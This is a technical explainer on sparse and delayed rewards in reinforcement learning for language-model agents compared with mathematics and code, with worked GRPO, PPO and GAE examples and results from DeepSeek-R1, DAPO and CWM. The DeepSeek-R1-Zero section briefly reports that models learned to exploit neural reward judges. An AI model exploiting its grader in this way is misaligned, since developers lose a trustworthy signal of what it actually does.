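# Sparse and delayed rewards in training language-model agents, compared with single-answer mathematics and code

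## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, on one answer and over many steps

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The program does not need to be shown a correct solution, as long as a person or another program can score what it did. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, divides the use of reinforcement learning on language models into three phases. From 2022, developers trained models on scores that represented human preferences. From 2023, they trained them on problems in mathematics and code, where software can check the answer. Since 2024, they have also trained agents, which are models that browse websites, run software or move about a simulated house, one action after another.

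An agent often receives its only reward at the end of a long attempt, based on whether it succeeded. Researchers call this reward sparse because nearly every action receives nothing, and delayed because it comes long after the actions that led to it. Many blame these two properties for the difficulty of training agents with methods that work well on mathematics.

### From a score to an update

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or part of one. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can yield different answers, and training depends on that variety. Wolfe's *Agentic RL* describes training as alternating between collecting a batch of scored attempts and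 changing the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, use the example of a model that attempts one mathematics problem eight times. A checking program, or verifier, gives each attempt a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training software then turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than a baseline, here the average reward of the eight attempts. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the tokens in attempts with a negative one, more strongly the further the advantage is from zero. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the rewards don't change the model.

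### A mathematics problem and a household chore

A model might be asked for the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5. It writes one response, perhaps a few hundred tokens of reasoning followed by the answer, 1. The verifier checks the answer, and the attempt ends.

A household chore takes an agent many steps. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) provides a simulated house that an agent can explore entirely through text. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) shows part of one attempt to clean a mug there and put it in the coffee machine. After six actions, the agent still has no mug. One action produced only the reply "Nothing happens." The agent then went to the sink, where it found an egg, a plate, a spatula and a spoon, and to a dining table, where it found a cup, a potato and some other things, but no mug. The prompt for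 the seventh action contains the task, the latest observation, the two observations and actions before it, and a list of more than thirty permitted actions. The model writes some reasoning and picks an action from the list.

Each such exchange, an action and the observation that comes back, is a step. The complete attempt, from the first observation to success or the step limit, is an episode. (Papers also use "turn" for a step, and "trajectory" or "rollout" for an episode.) The mathematics attempt is an episode with one step. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formalises the contrast this way, with T as the number of steps. For a single response, T equals 1, and the episode ends as soon as the model has written the response. For an agent, T is greater than 1, the next situation depends on both what the model wrote and how the world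 reacts, and the agent observes only part of that world. In ALFWorld, for example, it often has to open drawers and cabinets to find out what they contain.

In both kinds of episode, the update works on tokens. An agent's episode also contains text the model did not write, such as the description of the dining table. In the tool-using system that Wolfe describes, the training software masks the text that tools return, so the model does not learn to predict it.

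### The GRPO advantage, worked through

The usual way to compute the advantage is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a mathematics model, introduced. For a group of G attempts at the same task, with rewards R₁ to R_G, attempt number i gets the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean. Suppose an agent attempts the mug task eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. So each success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58.

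Scaling the reward doesn't change GRPO's advantages. Feng and colleagues award 10 points for a success, but this also multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by ten, so the factor cancels out. (They also deduct 0.1 for an invalid action, which this example leaves out.) A related method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), compares each episode with the average of the other seven and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For the same group, it gives +0.86 for a success and −0.29 for a failure. Within one group, both methods push the model in the same direction, but they weight easy, middling and hard tasks differently.

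Bay and Yearick prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the overall update points from the average failed attempt towards the average successful one and is scaled by the standard deviation of the rewards. The standard deviation is 0.433 when two of eight attempts succeed, reaches its maximum of 0.5 when four succeed, and is zero when all succeed or all fail.

GRPO copies an episode's advantage to every token in that episode. Suppose that in one of the six failures the agent finds the mug, picks it up, washes it in the sink and then puts it away in a cabinet. The first three actions were right, but their tokens get the same −0.58 as the tokens of the mistake. Successful episodes have the opposite flaw. If the agent visited the same empty dining table four times before it found the mug, the tokens for all four visits get +1.73. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame for a result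 is called credit assignment, and GRPO does not attempt it within an episode.

Comparing episodes partly corrects this problem. Suppose the agent picks up the mug in much the same situation in all eight episodes. The pushes on that action add up to 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding, so the update leaves its probability roughly unchanged. If the agent picks up the mug in both successes but in only three of the failures, the sum is about +1.7 and the action becomes more likely. A useful action therefore gains on average, even though it also appears in failures. In a small group, however, it may appear mostly in failed episodes by chance and become less likely. GRPO's coarse credit is therefore better described as noise than as a consistent error, and the practical question is how many episodes are needed to average it out.

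This averaging does not help when all eight attempts in a group fail. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from what may have been 400 steps of work. The same happens when all eight succeed. If an agent succeeds with probability p, Bay and Yearick give the chance of such a zero-variance group as p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is about 66% at a success rate of 5% and about 92% at 1%. The problem also affects mathematics training. Across the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, they put the chance at 44%, counting both problems that are too easy and problems that are too hard. *DAPO* (2025), a later variant of GRPO, discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones. This restores the signal but requires more attempts, which take a lot of computation when each episode is fifty steps long.

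Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second model, called the critic, to predict the remaining reward from the episode so far. A token's advantage can then depend on whether the expected outcome improved or worsened after it. *DeepSeekMath* dropped the critic because it is typically about as large as the model being trained, and because it is hard to train a critic to be accurate at every earlier token when only the last token is scored.

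### Rare, coarse and late

*AdaStep* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which the agent's reward is 0 at every step before the last, and at the last step is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. This is usually called "sparse reward", a term that covers several difficulties that can occur separately.

When success is rare, nearly all episodes score zero. The episodes within nearly every group then have identical scores, so training stalls because there is nothing to compare. This can happen even when rewards are immediate. For example, someone guessing at random on a four-digit lock learns at once whether each guess was right, but will be wrong 9,999 times in 10,000.

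The score may be coarse. A pass-or-fail reward gives zero both to an agent that washed the mug but left it in the wrong place and to one that got no further than the sink.

The score may also come late, many steps or tokens after the action that determined it. Even when an agent succeeds in half its episodes, which gives GRPO its strongest signal, a single score at the end of forty steps does not show which steps were responsible for the result.

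Fixing one of these difficulties can leave another in place. Suppose an agent repairs software and receives a reward after sixty steps, equal to the share of a test suite that its program passes. Passing 14 of 20 tests earns 0.7. Because this reward is graded, it can rank eight episodes even if none succeeded completely, so the group now provides a training signal. But the reward is as delayed as before, and the 0.7 can't be used to tell which edit fixed the tests that pass or broke those that fail.

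With graded scores, GRPO can reinforce partial success as strongly as complete success. Shridhar and colleagues count how many conditions of a goal the agent has met, for evaluation rather than as a training reward. The task of putting a hot potato on the countertop has three conditions, and an agent that puts a cold potato there meets one, for a score of 1/3. Suppose a developer used that score as the reward, and in a group of eight episodes, two earned 1/3 and the rest earned nothing. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, those two would get +1.73, the same as if they had succeeded completely. Training would keep reinforcing the cold-potato episodes at that strength until an episode in the group scored higher.

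A step-level reward addresses the delay because it arrives during the episode. Zhang and colleagues include it in their general formula for an agent's reward, which gives one value for completing the task, another for progress at a particular step, and zero otherwise. For example, the agent could earn a point as soon as it picks up the mug. But someone has to decide what counts as progress, which is easy in the mug task and much harder in an unfamiliar codebase.

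The confusion between sparse and delayed rewards is older than language-model agents. Pignatelli and colleagues write in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that the literature "often confounds" the two. When rewards are delayed, actions may often affect the outcome, but not immediately. When rewards are sparse, as the survey defines the term, the outcome hardly varies with the agent's actions, except in a few rare cases. In the survey's running example, an agent has to pick up a key and later use it to open a door, with the reward behind the door. Finding the whole sequence by chance for the first time is a problem of exploration. Once the agent has experienced such a success, working out that the key mattered is a problem of credit assignment.

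That distinction suggests a way to diagnose failed training. If the data contain plenty of successes, it is reasonable to suspect poor credit assignment. If they contain almost none, dividing credit more finely can do little to help. According to the survey, how many successes count as plenty is an open question, and experimenters often separate the two effects only by qualitative judgement.

### The claim under examination

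In May 2025 Feng and colleagues argued that training agents should be treated as a separate problem. They wrote that GRPO and related methods had succeeded largely on single-answer tasks such as mathematics and code, where "reward arrives immediately and credit assignment is straightforward". Agents act over tens of steps and tens of thousands of tokens, and an episode in ALFWorld may run to 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens. The reward sometimes comes only at the end, and the effect of an action may show only much later. A method that gives the whole episode one advantage treats all its steps alike. Feng and colleagues proposed a method that also compares actions at individual steps, and tested it on household and shopping tasks.

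The figures for ALFWorld are consistent with its set-up, which allows at most 512 tokens per response and so at most 25,600 over 50 steps. A mathematics answer is rewarded "immediately" if one counts steps, since it has only one, but the contrast with agent tasks can disappear if one counts tokens. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for reasoning, averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition. That is about as long as a full 50-step ALFWorld episode, and the answer is also judged only once, at the end. Other agent tasks are much longer, and Zhang cites a software-repair set-up that averaged about 64 steps and 131,000 tokens. But if household agents are harder to train than mathematics models that write equally long answers, the number of tokens before the reward cannot be the only reason.

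Feng and colleagues also speak of agents in "open-ended environments", by which they mean interactive worlds that an agent can move through along many different paths. Pignatelli and colleagues observe that when many paths lead to the goal, good behaviour is often more likely, but each decision gets only a little of the credit because none was indispensable.

"Open-ended" can also describe a task with no fixed goal, or one whose result no program can check, such as writing a good essay or finding an interesting research question. ALFWorld and most of the other benchmarks researchers have used to test the claim are not open-ended in that sense. ALFWorld's chores come in six types, from placing an object to heating, cooling or cleaning it first. Each has a definite end state, such as a clean mug in the coffee machine, and the simulator can check whether the agent has reached it.

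## Mathematics and code tasks that end in one checked answer

By early 2025, developers had shown that they could train a language model well on mathematics and code using only one automatic check at the end of each answer. Comparing their methods with agent training helps show which of the agents' difficulties are new.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning without the usual warm start of supervised training on demonstrations. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the training, reports that the team applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text.

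The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts. The first scored the answer. For a mathematics problem, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, and a program compared it with the reference answer, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, software ran the model's code on prepared tests. The second part rewarded the model for enclosing its reasoning in designated tags. Neither part depended on whether the reasoning was sound. The team did not use another neural network as the judge, because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges in large training runs. It also left out proofs, because their correctness is hard to determine automatically.

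For each update, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 updates. On the 2024 AIME, the model's accuracy with a single answer rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of 64 answers gave 86.7%. The final single-answer score was 71.0% in the original version of the paper, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). On the hardest of the five levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. On Codeforces, a competitive programming site, the finished model outperformed about 80% of human participants.

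The answers also grew longer throughout training. The team capped them at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 updates, then doubled the cap to 65,536, at which point both length and accuracy jumped. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek's researchers took this as a sign that the model had learned to spend more time on a problem and revise its work.

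Some of the growth in answer length in such runs may occur because GRPO, in its usual form, penalizes long wrong answers less per token. It averages over the tokens of each answer, so each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's wrong answers to 500 MATH questions were notably longer than its right ones, but harder questions tend to produce answers that are both longer and wrong, which would give the same pattern. Whatever caused the growth, accuracy rose a great deal without scores for any intermediate lines.

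### DAPO and the training that followed

Other groups had trouble repeating the result, even when training on single answers with a reliable checker. *DAPO*, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that an initial run of plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, a much smaller base model, reached 30% on AIME 2024, compared with 47% in DeepSeek's own run on the same model. It attributes the problem to noisy rewards, unstable training and a loss of variety in the sampled answers.

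They then added their fixes one at a time. The first left answers that hit the 20,480-token length cap out of the update, which raised the score from 30% to 36%. Plain GRPO had penalised these answers, even when their reasoning was sound but unfinished. Three further changes raised the score to 42%. Resampling to replace the zero-variance groups came last and raised it to 50%. This was the largest single gain, though its size may depend on the order in which the team added the changes.

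Resampling helped because the number of useful groups had been shrinking. As the model improved, it answered more problems correctly in all 16 attempts. Those problems still took up space in the batch, so the update became noisier. Refilling the batch with mixed groups meant generating more answers, but total training time hardly changed because the model needed fewer updates and the few longest answers in each batch already took up most of the generation time.

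DAPO does little for the hardest problems. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that DAPO gives every problem the same number of attempts, so it tends to discard problems the model rarely solves. *Reinforce-Ada* instead gives harder problems more attempts.

Much of this recipe is still in use. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's 17,000 training problems, its groups of 16 and its resampling, and gives extra weight to rare correct answers to hard problems. *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) saves partial attempts and restarts from the points where the final result is most uncertain. It reports better results than plain GRPO on most of its benchmarks, which include mathematics and small games, with fewer generated tokens per update.

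The checkers have changed more. DAPO rewrote its problems so that every answer was a whole number. Where the original answer was 11 − 2√6, the new question asked for the answer in the form k − m√n and then for the sum k + m + n, which is 19. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether two answers are equivalent, and finds that this matters most when answers are hard to compare by rule. Training now extends to proofs as well. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), a verifier model scores the proofs that another model writes and repairs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes training a model to check proofs, in responses of up to 64,000 tokens, with a second model awarding 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0. These rewards can include partial credit, and a model judge can be wrong, but the score still comes after the text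 is finished.

### Whether the reward is immediate

Feng and colleagues write that reward in single-answer tasks "arrives immediately", which is true if the whole answer counts as one action but not if each token does.

For GRPO, the two descriptions lead to essentially the same training. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(answer | question) = Σₜ log π(tokenₜ | question, earlier tokens)

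Here π is the probability that the model assigns. If we ignore GRPO's limits on update size and its averaging over length, the update moves the parameters in the direction that increases this quantity, multiplied by the answer's advantage. Treating the answer as one action gives the left side, and treating it as 20,000 actions that share one late reward gives the right side. The two sides are equal, so calling the reward "immediate" does not make the learning problem easier.

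An agent's episode adds a second sum, for the probabilities of the observations:

log P(episode) = Σ log π(model's tokens) + Σ log P(observations)

The second sum depends on the environment and contains none of the model's parameters, so it drops out of the update. The update is again a sum over the tokens that the model wrote, with every term multiplied by the same advantage.

Credit assignment within an answer is not straightforward either, although Feng and colleagues describe it that way. *DeepSeek-R1* gives an example in which the model squares an equation, rearranges it, writes "Wait, wait", and starts again. If the final answer is right, GRPO reinforces the abandoned algebra as strongly as the correction. *DeepSeek-R1* cites such revisions as one reason a critic struggles to predict the final reward from a partial answer.

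The same paper includes a small experiment on delay. PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how far back from the end the actual result directly affects training, rather than through the critic's predictions. At λ = 0.95, a common default, the result's direct weight shrinks by 5% with each token, to about 0.6% a hundred tokens before the end. At λ = 1 it does not shrink. On MATH, with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 and nearly as well at λ = 1. This is one model on one benchmark, but it suggests that delay can also hurt training on single-answer tasks, and that a suitable method can largely prevent this.

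DeepSeek-R1-Zero's later token cap was more than two and a half times the length of a full ALFWorld episode, so length in tokens alone can't separate single-answer tasks from agent tasks.

### What an environment changes

Some differences between agent tasks and single-answer tasks have nothing to do with reward. An agent has to read text that it did not write, such as an error message or a web page, and continue sensibly. Every later action depends on this text, some of which may look unlike anything the model would have written. The text can also help the agent recover from mistakes. For example, a failed test shows halfway through a task that an edit was wrong, even though it comes with no score. A model in the middle of a mathematics answer gets no such feedback.

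Episodes also take a lot of time and computing resources. Each of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers needed only the model and an automatic check. A software agent needs a working copy of a project, with its dependencies installed, and a test suite that may take a long time to run. DeepSeek's researchers say that long evaluation times kept them from applying reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering. Their later model, DeepSeek-R1, resolved 49.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, against 42.0% for the company's earlier DeepSeek-V3. In mathematics, where training had been extensive, the two models scored 79.8% and 39.2% on AIME 2024. Slow episodes would hold back training even if every step had its own reward. They also make a noisy reward a bigger problem, because there are fewer episodes over which to average the noise.

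Other differences, such as hidden state, change the reward itself by making success rarer or weakening the link between good actions and good scores. A mathematics question normally contains everything needed to answer it, while the mug in ALFWorld may be in any of several closed cabinets. All the episodes in a group start with the mug in the same place, so an agent that happens to open the right cabinet first gets a positive advantage for a lucky guess. That luck averages out only across many different houses.

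Chance in the environment has a similar effect. If a program checks a mathematics answer by a fixed rule, the same text always gets the same score, and any variation in scores within a group comes from what the model wrote. On a live website, a page may fail to load in one episode but load in another. The same actions can then get different scores, and GRPO will reinforce them in one episode and discourage them in the other.

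Some agent actions cannot be undone. A model that makes an algebra mistake can write "wait" and try again, using some extra tokens. An agent that has deleted the only copy of a file, or ordered the wrong item, may have made success impossible. If this happens at step 5 of 50, training penalizes the remaining 45 steps along with the mistake. Environments vary a lot in how reversible actions are. In ALFWorld, for example, an agent can usually take a mug back out of a cabinet. Reversibility also affects which training methods are practical. Restarting from a partial mathematics answer, as Wang and colleagues do, requires only the saved text, but restarting from a partial episode requires restoring the environment to its earlier state, which is easy in a puzzle game and may be impossible on a live website.

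The model's prior knowledge is probably the difference that most affects how rare success is. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics and code and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The researchers acknowledge that the base model could therefore already produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, which was the starting average on AIME, the chance that 16 attempts all fail is about 7%. Records of agents working through a task step by step, with their reasoning, are much scarcer. An agent may therefore start with almost no successes because its model was trained on too little relevant data, regardless of when the reward comes. A model trained on more of that data might not have this problem.

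### Four kinds of task in one training run

Most comparisons between mathematics and agent training involve different models, methods and budgets. Meta's FAIR CodeGen team (2025) avoided this in *CWM* by training one model, the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model (CWM), on both. The team trained it jointly on four kinds of task with a variant of GRPO, using groups of eight attempts and one score at the end of each episode.

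| Kind of task | Form and limit | Score at the end | Training problems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | One response, up to 64,000 tokens | 1 if the answer matches, otherwise −1 | 278,000 | 76.0% on AIME 2024, 68.2% on AIME 2025 |
| Coding | One response, up to 64,000 tokens | 1 if all tests pass, otherwise −1 | 81,000 | 68.6% on LiveCodeBench v5 |
| Agentic coding | Several steps, with a command line and file editing | Same tests as coding | Drawn from the coding problems | 26.3% on Terminal-Bench, the nearest benchmark |
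| Software engineering | Up to 128 steps and 131,000 tokens | 1 if hidden tests pass, otherwise 0 or −1 | 12,600 | 53.9% on SWE-bench Verified |

In the second stage of training, the model could also call a Python interpreter up to four times in a small share of the mathematics tasks. The results come from benchmarks of different difficulty, so they don't show which skill the model learned faster. The differences in what the team had to do for each kind of task are more informative.

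Software engineering needed the most preparation. Although the team had already trained the model on three million recorded interactions between agents and software projects, early versions struggled to get through long episodes without errors in the format of their commands. Without examples in the right format, the model resolved hardly any issues. The team therefore ran reinforcement learning on software tasks, added high-quality successful episodes to the supervised training data of an earlier version of the model, and started again. Over these rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 30% to 37% and then 43%, before the final joint training.

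The prepared model still never solved 5,700 of the 12,600 software problems (about 45%), even with at least 32 attempts at each. For these problems, the team put the hidden test into the prompt as a hint, which raised the success rate to about 30%. At that rate, only about 6% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success. The team removed the hints later in training. It also gave partial credit to failed fixes that were similar enough to the reference solution, scoring them 0 instead of −1. Both measures address rare success but don't make the reward arrive any earlier.

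Length caused a different problem, which the team corrected for all four kinds of task. Longer episodes fail more often, so most of the tokens in a batch belong to failures. Suppose two of eight episodes succeed, with 20,000 tokens each, and six fail, with 60,000 tokens each. With scores of 1 and −1, the ordinary average is −0.5, so a success gets an advantage of +1.5 and a failure −0.5. The downward pushes, summed over all tokens, are then three times as large as the upward ones. Weighting the average by length changes it to −0.8 and the advantages to +1.8 and −0.2, which makes the two totals equal. The team also stopped dividing by each episode's length, to avoid rewarding long failures.

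The team took two other measures, each for a problem in a different kind of task. In mathematics and coding, answers lengthened so quickly early in training that the team reduced the reward for correct answers above 8,000 tokens, then gradually raised this threshold to 64,000. In software engineering, some episodes succeeded despite containing gibberish, and training reinforced the gibberish too because GRPO assigns credit coarsely. The team therefore filtered out episodes that contained rare and improbable tokens.

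With this preparation, rewarding the agent at the end did improve its intermediate steps. After 4,000 updates, it ran tests in 74% of software episodes, up from 57%. It also got better at finding the right files, editing 66% of those that the reference solution changed, up from 58%. The partial credit for similar fixes may have helped it find the right files, but it received no reward for running tests.

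A more recent run also suggests that agents don't always gain less from reinforcement learning. *Gumbel Substitution* (2026) reports gains on all eight benchmarks after a single run, from 3.3 points on a set of science questions to 46.4 points on TMax, where the agent had up to 48 steps. The gain on AIME 2026 was 15.4 points. These figures don't measure learning speed, because the model scored 74.2% on AIME 2026 before the run and could gain at most 25.8 points there. Part of the AIME gain also came from the model learning to finish within the token limit.

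CWM's software score depended heavily on the agent's tools. It was 53.9% with the set used in training, 42.1% with the command line alone, and 37.6% with Mini-SWE-Agent, a simpler outside system. Some of what the agent had learned was evidently specific to one set of tools, and a different reward schedule would not obviously fix that.

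## How length and delay weaken the training signal: calculations and synthetic tests

In real tasks, rare success and delayed reward tend to occur together, because a task with more steps usually has more places to fail. Simple probability calculations and specially built puzzles let researchers study each difficulty separately.

### When every part has to succeed

Suppose a task consists of n sub-tasks, the agent completes each with probability p regardless of the others, and the episode earns a reward only if all n succeed. The agent then completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.9, this gives:

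| Sub-tasks | Success rate for the whole task | Chance of a success in a group of eight | Average number of episodes per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 97% | 3 |
| 20 | 12% | 65% | 8 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4% | 194 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.02% | about 38,000 |

If an agent gets 90% of sub-tasks right, 96% of groups still contain only failures when a task has 50 sub-tasks. Those groups provide no training signal for GRPO.

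By the same formula, small increases in p greatly improve success on long tasks. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.95 makes success on the 50-part task about 15 times as common (7.7%). At 0.98, the agent succeeds 36% of the time, slightly more often than it completes the 10-part task at 0.9. The number of steps therefore matters less than the chance of completing all of them. This calculation does not account for delay.

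Real sub-tasks are not independent, so an agent that can notice a mistake and retry will do better than pⁿ, while one that loses track of earlier results will do worse. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) measured the second effect by chaining school mathematics problems so that each answer feeds into the next. In one example, a babysitter's earnings determine the price of a wallet, and the money still needed for the wallet determines the length of a letter. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 82.8% of single problems, but only 35.1% of two-problem chains and 3.6% of five-problem chains. Independent errors would have given 68.5% and 38.9%. *h1* attributes the gap to skills beyond those needed for single problems, such as keeping track of intermediate values.

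The model was then trained using only a check of the final answer. When it trained only on five-problem chains, its accuracy on them fell from 3.6% to 1.5%. A curriculum that started with single problems and added one link at a time, with 200 updates at each length, raised accuracy on five-problem chains to 9.8%. The comparison runs used the same amount of computation. The curriculum's reward was just as coarse and delayed, but each stage began with problems the model could sometimes solve.

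Rare success can't explain all of these results, however. One run used a random mixture of all five lengths, including plenty of single problems that the model could already solve. It still ended with no correct five-problem chains, and its accuracy on two-problem chains fell to 12.7%.

### One score for everything that follows

Now suppose that success is common, and an agent completes a 40-step task about half the time. At step 5 it can search either the kitchen or the bedroom, and searching the kitchen raises its chance of success from 50% to 55%. Each episode still ends only in success or failure, which depends mostly on the other 39 steps. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points at twice its standard error would take about 800 episodes with each choice. If the environment scored the choice immediately and consistently, one episode with each would be enough.

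Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the effect of an action is mixed up with the effects of the actions before and after it, so the update becomes noisier as episodes get longer. Delay weakens the signal because of the randomness between the action and the score, and a language model adds some randomness with every token it samples. If the last 35 steps always went the same way, a score at step 40 would be as informative as one at step 5.

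Noise of this kind averages out over enough episodes. In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) solved a mathematical model in which only the average matters. An agent makes a series of movements and earns most of its reward for finishing close to a target. When the agent started far from a small target and so rarely hit it, learning time grew exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions and with the square of the starting distance. Dividing the journey into more steps made almost no difference to learning time. The agent first learned to reach the target and later straightened its path to save effort.

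This result supports the view that rare success is the greater obstacle, but the model doesn't capture the main drawback of delay. It assumes very small updates and very many episodes, which a real training run would have to generate. Under these assumptions, as Vastola and Rajan note, the updates have no variance.

### How a critic carries credit backwards

A critic can reduce the noise by predicting the result before it arrives. PPO usually combines the critic's predictions with the actual result through generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced for simulated robots. Let V(sₜ) be the critic's prediction of future reward just before token t, and rₜ the reward for that token. With no discount on later rewards (a discount factor of 1), the prediction error and the advantage are

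δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The error δₜ measures how much the expected outcome changed after token t. Suppose the critic estimates an agent's chance of success at 25% while the agent searches for a mug, and at 60% once it has found one. The action that found the mug then has an error of +0.35, even though the environment has given no reward yet. If the agent later ruins the task, the mistake that ruined it gets a negative error.

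The decay parameter λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later errors count. At λ = 0, only the immediate change in the prediction matters. This keeps noise low, but an inaccurate critic will push the model in the wrong direction. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out and leave the final result minus V(sₜ), which includes all the randomness from later steps. Schulman and colleagues consider the bias from an inaccurate critic more harmful than noise, because even unlimited data does not remove it.

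At the usual λ = 0.95, the last prediction error, which includes the actual result, has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, for a token 100 places earlier, and about 5 × 10⁻²³ for one 1,000 places earlier. An ALFWorld agent may write 512 tokens in a single step, so the final result may have almost no direct influence on any step but the last. Earlier steps then depend on the critic's value estimates for their training signal. If the critic has not learned that finding the mug makes success more likely, the tokens that led to the mug get an advantage near zero, even in a successful episode.

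The critic also has to learn from the same late results. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied this on long single-answer mathematics problems in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*. When the critic is trained with λ = 0.95, its target for an early token consists almost entirely of its own later predictions. They therefore trained the critic with λ = 1 and kept 0.95 for the model's advantages. They also trained the critic in advance on answers from a fixed model. Without this, the critic rated unfinished answers too low, which gave early tokens a spurious advantage and led the model to produce short answers. With both changes, accuracy on AIME rose from 5.6% to 41.9%.

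It is unclear how much of that came from fixing the decay. Yuan and colleagues report 29.4% for a run without separate settings of λ, but its results match those of a run with λ = 1 for both critic and model on three of four measures. If these are the same run, the result shows the harm from noise in the model's updates, not from decay in the critic's targets. Their other comparisons fit the trade-off well. With the critic's λ fixed at 1, accuracy was 34.3% when the model's λ was 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. *DeepSeek-R1* found the opposite, with λ = 1 better than 0.95, perhaps because its critic was also trained with λ = 0.95 in the weaker run.

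The best value of λ also depends on the length of the answer. *VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, sets λ = 1 − 1/(αl), where l is the answer's length in tokens and α is a constant. The final reward then reaches back over a fixed share of the answer instead of a fixed number of tokens.

### Paying the reward earlier

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) analysed both ends of this trade-off in *RUDDER*, before developers trained language-model agents this way. In temporal-difference learning, each prediction learns from the next one, as at λ = 0. They proved that the number of updates needed to correct the bias can grow exponentially with the number of steps of delay. For example, if each update closes a tenth of the gap, the first reward moves the last prediction by a tenth, the one before it by a tenth of that, and so on. Monte Carlo learning avoids this bias by using complete results,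 as at λ = 1. But it has to average over all the ways an episode might continue, and the number of situations that a late reward affects can grow exponentially with the delay.

Their remedy is to move the reward to the steps that produced it. A second network learns to predict the final return from the sequence so far, and each step receives the change in that prediction. They compare this to a watch repairer deciding whether a particular brand is worth repairing. A repairer who knows the average delivery cost can add it to the repair cost immediately, and then needs to average only over repairs.

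Redistribution doesn't change the total reward for each episode, so it doesn't change the best policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions). RUDDER learned exponentially faster than temporal-difference methods on artificial tasks with delayed rewards. It also improved PPO's scores on Atari games, especially those with delayed rewards.

The exponential result for temporal-difference learning doesn't apply to GRPO, which has no step-by-step predictions to correct and is affected only by the noise. Redistributing reward can't help an agent that never succeeds, because its return is zero in every episode and there is nothing to redistribute.

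### Three rewards for the same task

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) accounts for both rare success and delay in one calculation. It compares three ways of rewarding an episode of n sub-tasks: a single pass-or-fail score, a score at the end for the share of sub-tasks completed, and a separate reward for each sub-task at the step where the agent completes it.

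For each, they calculate the signal-to-noise ratio of the update, which is the size of the average update divided by its standard deviation from one episode to the next. Averaging over N independent episodes multiplies the ratio by √N, so if the single-episode ratio halves, training needs four times as many episodes for an equally reliable update.

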